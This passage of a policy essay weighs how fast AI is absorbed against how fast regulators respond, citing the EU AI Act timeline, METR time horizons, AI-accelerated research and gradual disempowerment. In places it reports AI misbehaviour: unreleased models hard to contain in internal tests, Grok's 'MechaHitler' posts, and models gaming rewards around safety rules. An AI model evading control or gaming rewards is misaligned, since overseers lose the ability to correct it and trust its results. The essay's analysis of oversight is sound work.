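| Review | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Consultation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Appeals, on average | 3.6 | 3.6 | 10.8 | 18 |
| Total | 31.6 | 16.6 | 23.8 | 31 |

In the last column, more and longer lawsuits cancel almost all of the average gain. However, a project that nobody contests takes 13 months instead of 28, while one that ends up in court takes 43 instead of 46. AI could therefore make routine permits much faster but do almost nothing for a disputed power line or reactor.

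## How much time is left for oversight

If AI makes routine approvals faster, useful products reach people sooner, but regulators and the public also have less time to notice a bad one. *Oversight time* is the time between an AI ability appearing and its large effects, less the time overseers need to respond:

oversight time = E − R

where E is the number of years from the ability to its large effects, and R is the number of years overseers take to notice a problem, judge it and put a remedy into force. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

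| | E | R | Oversight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow absorption | 8 | 5 | 3 years |
| Fast absorption | 2 | 5 | 3 years late |
| Fast absorption and faster overseers | 2 | 1.5 | Half a year |

A remedy that comes three years late may still be worth having, but it will be harder to carry out. Hospitals that have relied on a faulty system for three years, for example, may have laid off the staff who used to do its work.

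When absorption becomes four times as fast, these overseers have to become 2.5 times as fast just to avoid being late. They can't regain their original three-year margin, because even an instant response would leave only two years.

Overseers can also start work before an ability exists. If they start H years early, their oversight time is H + E − R, so a four-year head start would give the late overseers in the second row one year of oversight time. But they would have to guess what is coming. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted how AI would develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that his technical predictions were eerily accurate, but that his predictions about AI's effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

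### How long laws take

Five years is a realistic value for R. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its main rules for high-risk systems still didn't apply in October 2026, when the European Parliament's researchers last updated their timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Years after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans on certain uses | February 2025 | 3.8 |
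| Rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | August 2025 | 4.3 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027 | 6.6 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2028 | 7.3 |

The EU's high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and in August 2027 for products. In May 2026 the EU postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12, partly because companies still had no technical standards to follow. The Commission had requested the standards in May 2023. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard.

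Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU only gained time. Her main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. People who want strict rules have a different reason to dislike the postponement, since companies can keep installing these systems until the rules apply.

Lawmakers moved faster on two other problems. The Commission's proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so the Parliament and the member states added one. It took effect two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. The 2026 amendment also banned AI that makes intimate deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026, about 11 months after a scandal over sexualized images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. In both cases, a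 suitable bill was already going through the legislature, so lawmakers could skip the slowest part of the work.

American agencies often take years too. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined 16 federal rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. In 2012 it found that workplace safety standards issued since 1981 had taken more than seven years on average. Unlike the eight months for the nuclear testing rule, these figures include the work an agency does before it publishes its proposal.

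International agreements usually take even longer. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That would be very quick, but a framework still has to become law in each country before anyone can enforce it.

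A smaller group had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security two weeks earlier. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The alerts could still help, because overseers can't respond to a problem until they hear about it.

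### What AI may learn in the meantime

A rule can be out of date by the time it applies. The best-known measure of how quickly this might happen comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then works out the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, which it calls the AI's *time horizon*. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do everything a person can do in two hours.

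The longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to an update from METR (2026). More recent growth seems faster, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new version of the measure with longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially.

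Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks when an agency starts work on a rule that takes four years. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, it will reach about 116 hours by the time the rule is finished, or nearly three weeks of full-time work. If it doubles every four months, it will reach 4,096 hours, or about two years of work. The agency would have based its rule on a system that answers questions and drafts letters, but the rule would apply to one that can carry out a large project.

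These are extrapolations, and the measurements behind them are uncertain for long tasks. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Equal multiples of the time horizon may also not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

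Progress on real work also looks slower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real work followed the same trend as the tests, it would lag them by about 20 months at the faster doubling time and almost three years at the slower one. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the lag may be longer. This lag would help oversight, because regulators would see a new ability in test results well before most companies could rely on it.

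### Developers, governments and armed forces

Slow absorption gives this kind of warning only if the danger comes from ordinary companies. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project says that adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces matters most, and accepts that factories may take much longer. But if an AI company uses its own models to build a far more capable one, or an army gives AI control of weapons, serious harm could follow before most hospitals have changed their record systems. In the formula, E would be short even though the rest of society absorbed AI slowly.

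These groups also don't always wait until AI is safe. The AI Futures Project gives the example of Grok. After an update in July 2025, the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted offensive messages for hours. xAI briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much the company's own systems were speeding up its research. Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that capabilities were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. The cause is less certain than the acceleration, because METR cited no decisive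 evidence that AI was responsible, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

Under its safety policy, Anthropic crosses a threshold for this situation when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible reason. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR says she thinks Anthropic has already met it, though she had not seen the unredacted assessment.

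Faster research shortens the head start that overseers can get. Suppose a regulator needs five years to respond to a new AI ability and starts work four years before it expects the ability to arrive. If the large effects follow two years after the ability arrives, the regulator expects to finish with a year to spare. If research goes twice as fast, the ability arrives after two years and the regulator finishes a year late, even if companies adopt the ability no faster than before.

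It isn't clear how long the acceleration will last. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling of research speed, mostly from extra AI labour, is hard to reconcile with the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments already limits research severely, though the shortage could still become a bottleneck later.

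### Models that nobody outside can buy

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described models far more powerful than any the companies have released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that these models have been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, and others want to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether the companies should keep future models for their own use.

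Keeping a model inside the company would prevent strangers from misusing it, but fewer people could notice its faults. When a hospital buys AI, doctors, patients, insurers and lawyers can complain about it, whereas a model used only for its developer's research may be seen by a few hundred employees, who want it to succeed. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

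The best reason to be less worried is Narayanan and Kapoor's point that risks arise when AI is deployed, and institutions can step in then. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they conclude that the speed of technical progress matters less than people fear. They want policymakers to build resilience, the ability to react quickly to harm that nobody predicted. For example, few people expected chatbots to feed some users' delusions, and the election manipulation that many predicted had not materialized when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025. They are also turning their tests of AI agents into an early warning system for abilities that could transform real work.

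Resilience is a good idea whichever side is right. But a developer that gives a model access to the company's own computers and research has deployed that model, whether or not the company ever sells it. So even if risks arise at deployment, there may be few points at which to intervene, most of them under the developer's control. A 2025 California law added a small one by requiring large AI developers to send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

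Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that keeping AI under control without giving it the right goals doesn't "even seem particularly hard". The reports from Anthropic and OpenAI are evidence against this, though they come from anonymous employees and Mills gives few details of the tests. If the developers do find a way to keep AI under control, the case for relying on the later stages of deployment becomes much stronger.

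### How competition could push people out of decisions

People could also lose control slowly, without any AI escaping or any company intending it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, describes one way this could happen. Companies first buy software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that they let it manage staff directly, and eventually it replaces the chief executive. Companies that automate more grow faster than those that keep people in charge, and they increasingly trade with each other, mining, building and transporting goods in a network that no person understands. Since few of their customers are human, less of what they make is useful to people, and they eventually use up resources that people need to live.

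This outcome can occur even if no company wants it, because a company whose director refuses to automate loses business to others and the process continues. Suppose ten insurers each make a profit of 5% of revenue and spend another 3% on people who check AI's decisions. Nine of them stop checking, and competition forces them to pass the whole saving on to customers. The nine still make 5%, while the tenth has to match their prices and makes only 2%. Each insurer therefore has a reason to stop checking, even though all ten might have preferred to keep the checkers.

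*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to governments and culture. These institutions serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason weakens if AI does the work and fights the wars. The paper compares governments that rely on AI in this way to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. People's losses of influence could also reinforce each other, because companies with little need for human workers could lobby for laws that suit them, and people would have less economic power to resist.

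Critics have questioned whether this could happen if AI systems do what they are told. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Critch that shareholders would presumably want something from their companies' growth, so a web of companies that produces nothing for people suggests that their AI isn't serving its owners. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a similar objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that if developers can make each system follow its designers' intentions at little extra cost, people can ask their AI what is likely to happen and tell it to protect their interests. He worries more about a few people using AI to seize power from everyone else.

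This objection is convincing for the end of Critch's story, in which even the owners lose, but weaker for the earlier stages. A factory owner can get what she wants from her factory while it pollutes the river for everyone downstream, and good advice doesn't help those people unless they also have the power to act on it. People with few assets would depend on governments to look after them, and *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that this relationship will weaken.

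Today's small AI-run businesses are far from forming a web of this kind, and still need people to sign leases and approve large purchases. But the insurers' problem can arise without an automated economy, wherever a check costs money and customers can't see whether a company performs it. A law requiring all ten insurers to keep their checkers would remove the disadvantage of doing so, provided a regulator could tell which insurers were obeying it.

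### Giving overseers the same tools

The obvious remedy is to reduce R by letting overseers use AI too. *The AI Adoption Gap*, a 2025 paper from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that the US government is adopting AI more slowly than private companies. If the gap grows, officials may be unable to understand or check what companies are doing. They may also rush to adopt AI after a crisis, with too little testing. The paper recommends removing barriers to safe use now and preparing in case government stays behind, for instance by building outside expertise that officials could call on in an emergency.

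Another Forethought paper, *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), suggests that society try to get some tools early, such as those for forecasting, for judging whether claims are true, and for negotiating and verifying agreements. Market demand will probably produce some of these eventually. But if AI improves quickly, getting a tool six months sooner could mean having it before AI gains a dangerous ability.

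AI can also check whether companies obey the rules. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier argue that AI will make it much cheaper for companies to write reports, keep records and look for violations. They propose laws that take effect only once compliance software is good and cheap enough, so a legislature could do the slow work of passing a law before companies were able to comply at low cost. If the EU had tied the high-risk rules to the standards companies needed, it might not have had to amend the Act to postpone them. But somebody would have to decide when the software was ready, and the companies covered by the law would have a reason to say it wasn't.

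An automated check is also weaker if the developer can practise on it. Suppose a regulator's software finds 90% of the faults in AI systems. A developer with a copy can fix all of those before the inspection, and the system will pass with the other 10% still in it. The system has improved, but its clean result is little evidence about the faults the software can't find, so inspectors would need some tests that the developer has never seen.

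### Who gains more from the same AI?

Adopters currently have several advantages. One is that much of their work can be tested quickly, such as by whether code runs or a customer buys. Overseers more often have to judge whether a risk is acceptable or an explanation is honest, and AI is worse at such judgments. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who commented on the results, wasn't surprised that AI falls short on open-ended tasks.

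AI developers can also use their newest models before anyone else. If overseers' models are six months older and the time horizon doubles every four to seven months, the developers' models can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long. A regulator that must follow the usual purchasing process may be several years behind.

Better AI wouldn't give overseers information that companies withhold. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its assessment but had the right to redact non-public information. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did so to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material, but readers can't check those conclusions.

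Overseers have some advantages. A regulator can demand company records that a rival could only guess at. It can also make the company prove that a system is safe, so the company has to do the expensive analysis. AI makes the regulator's part cheaper because it can search a million pages of logs for signs of a known fault. And when thousands of customers use copies of the same model, a regulator can get them all corrected with one order to the developer.

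So AI probably helps overseers a lot with known problems and much less with new ones. With AI, a bank supervisor could check every loan for a kind of discrimination the law already defines. But when an AI agent does something nobody has seen before, the supervisor's main problem is deciding whether it matters, and AI may hardly reduce that part of R.

### Slowing the developers down

Governments or companies could also postpone new AI abilities until overseers are ready, which would increase H in the formula. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Under the proposal, companies would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

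Such limits require a measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. A developer can calculate it easily and track it throughout training, whereas METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model's time horizon.

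Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied a few days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make the model much better at those tasks but no better at predicting text, so Kaplan expects a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Mills reports that reinforcement learning also makes capable models better at gaming their rewards, sometimes by getting around safety rules. A badly chosen limit could therefore slow AI a little and make it harder to control.

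A broader set of tests would be harder to game but slower to run. Whatever the measure, the agreement would have to include every leading developer, or those that signed would face the same problem as the tenth insurer. Employees told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. One company's delay helps overseers only if its rivals don't reach the same ability in the meantime.

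### Which delays are worth keeping

A company in a hurry will be tempted to remove delays that protect people along with those that only waste their time. Gradual release is one delay that can protect people. Suppose an AI system for choosing drug doses has a hidden fault that kills one patient in 1,000, and the deaths take six months to come to light. If hospitals use it on a million patients at once, about 1,000 will die. If they try it on 3,000 first and wait six months, an average of three will die, and there is a 95% chance of at least one death. One death might not be enough for doctors to recognize the fault, so a careful trial would need more patients or a comparison group.

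Waiting also allows deaths that a good system would have prevented. If a sound version would save 100 of the million patients in those six months, the wait is worthwhile when the chance of such a fault is more than about 9%. A six-month trial would rarely be worthwhile for a system that schedules cleaning staff.

AI threatens these two delays differently from ordinary slowness. A hospital that takes a year to fill in its purchasing forms can learn from other hospitals' mistakes in that time. AI can fill in the forms within a day, which removes this accidental protection. To keep it, somebody has to introduce a deliberate wait, such as a trial period or a limit on the number of patients, and defend it against those who would profit from going faster. This is difficult even after a law has passed. The EU, for example, postponed its legal safeguards without postponing the technology.

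Deliberate delay should be easiest to keep where a company already needs permission to start. Drug agencies, aviation authorities and nuclear regulators can speed up their paperwork and still require trials. Delay is harder to keep for office software, which a company can install whenever it likes. An AI company that uses a new model for its own research usually doesn't need anyone's permission either.
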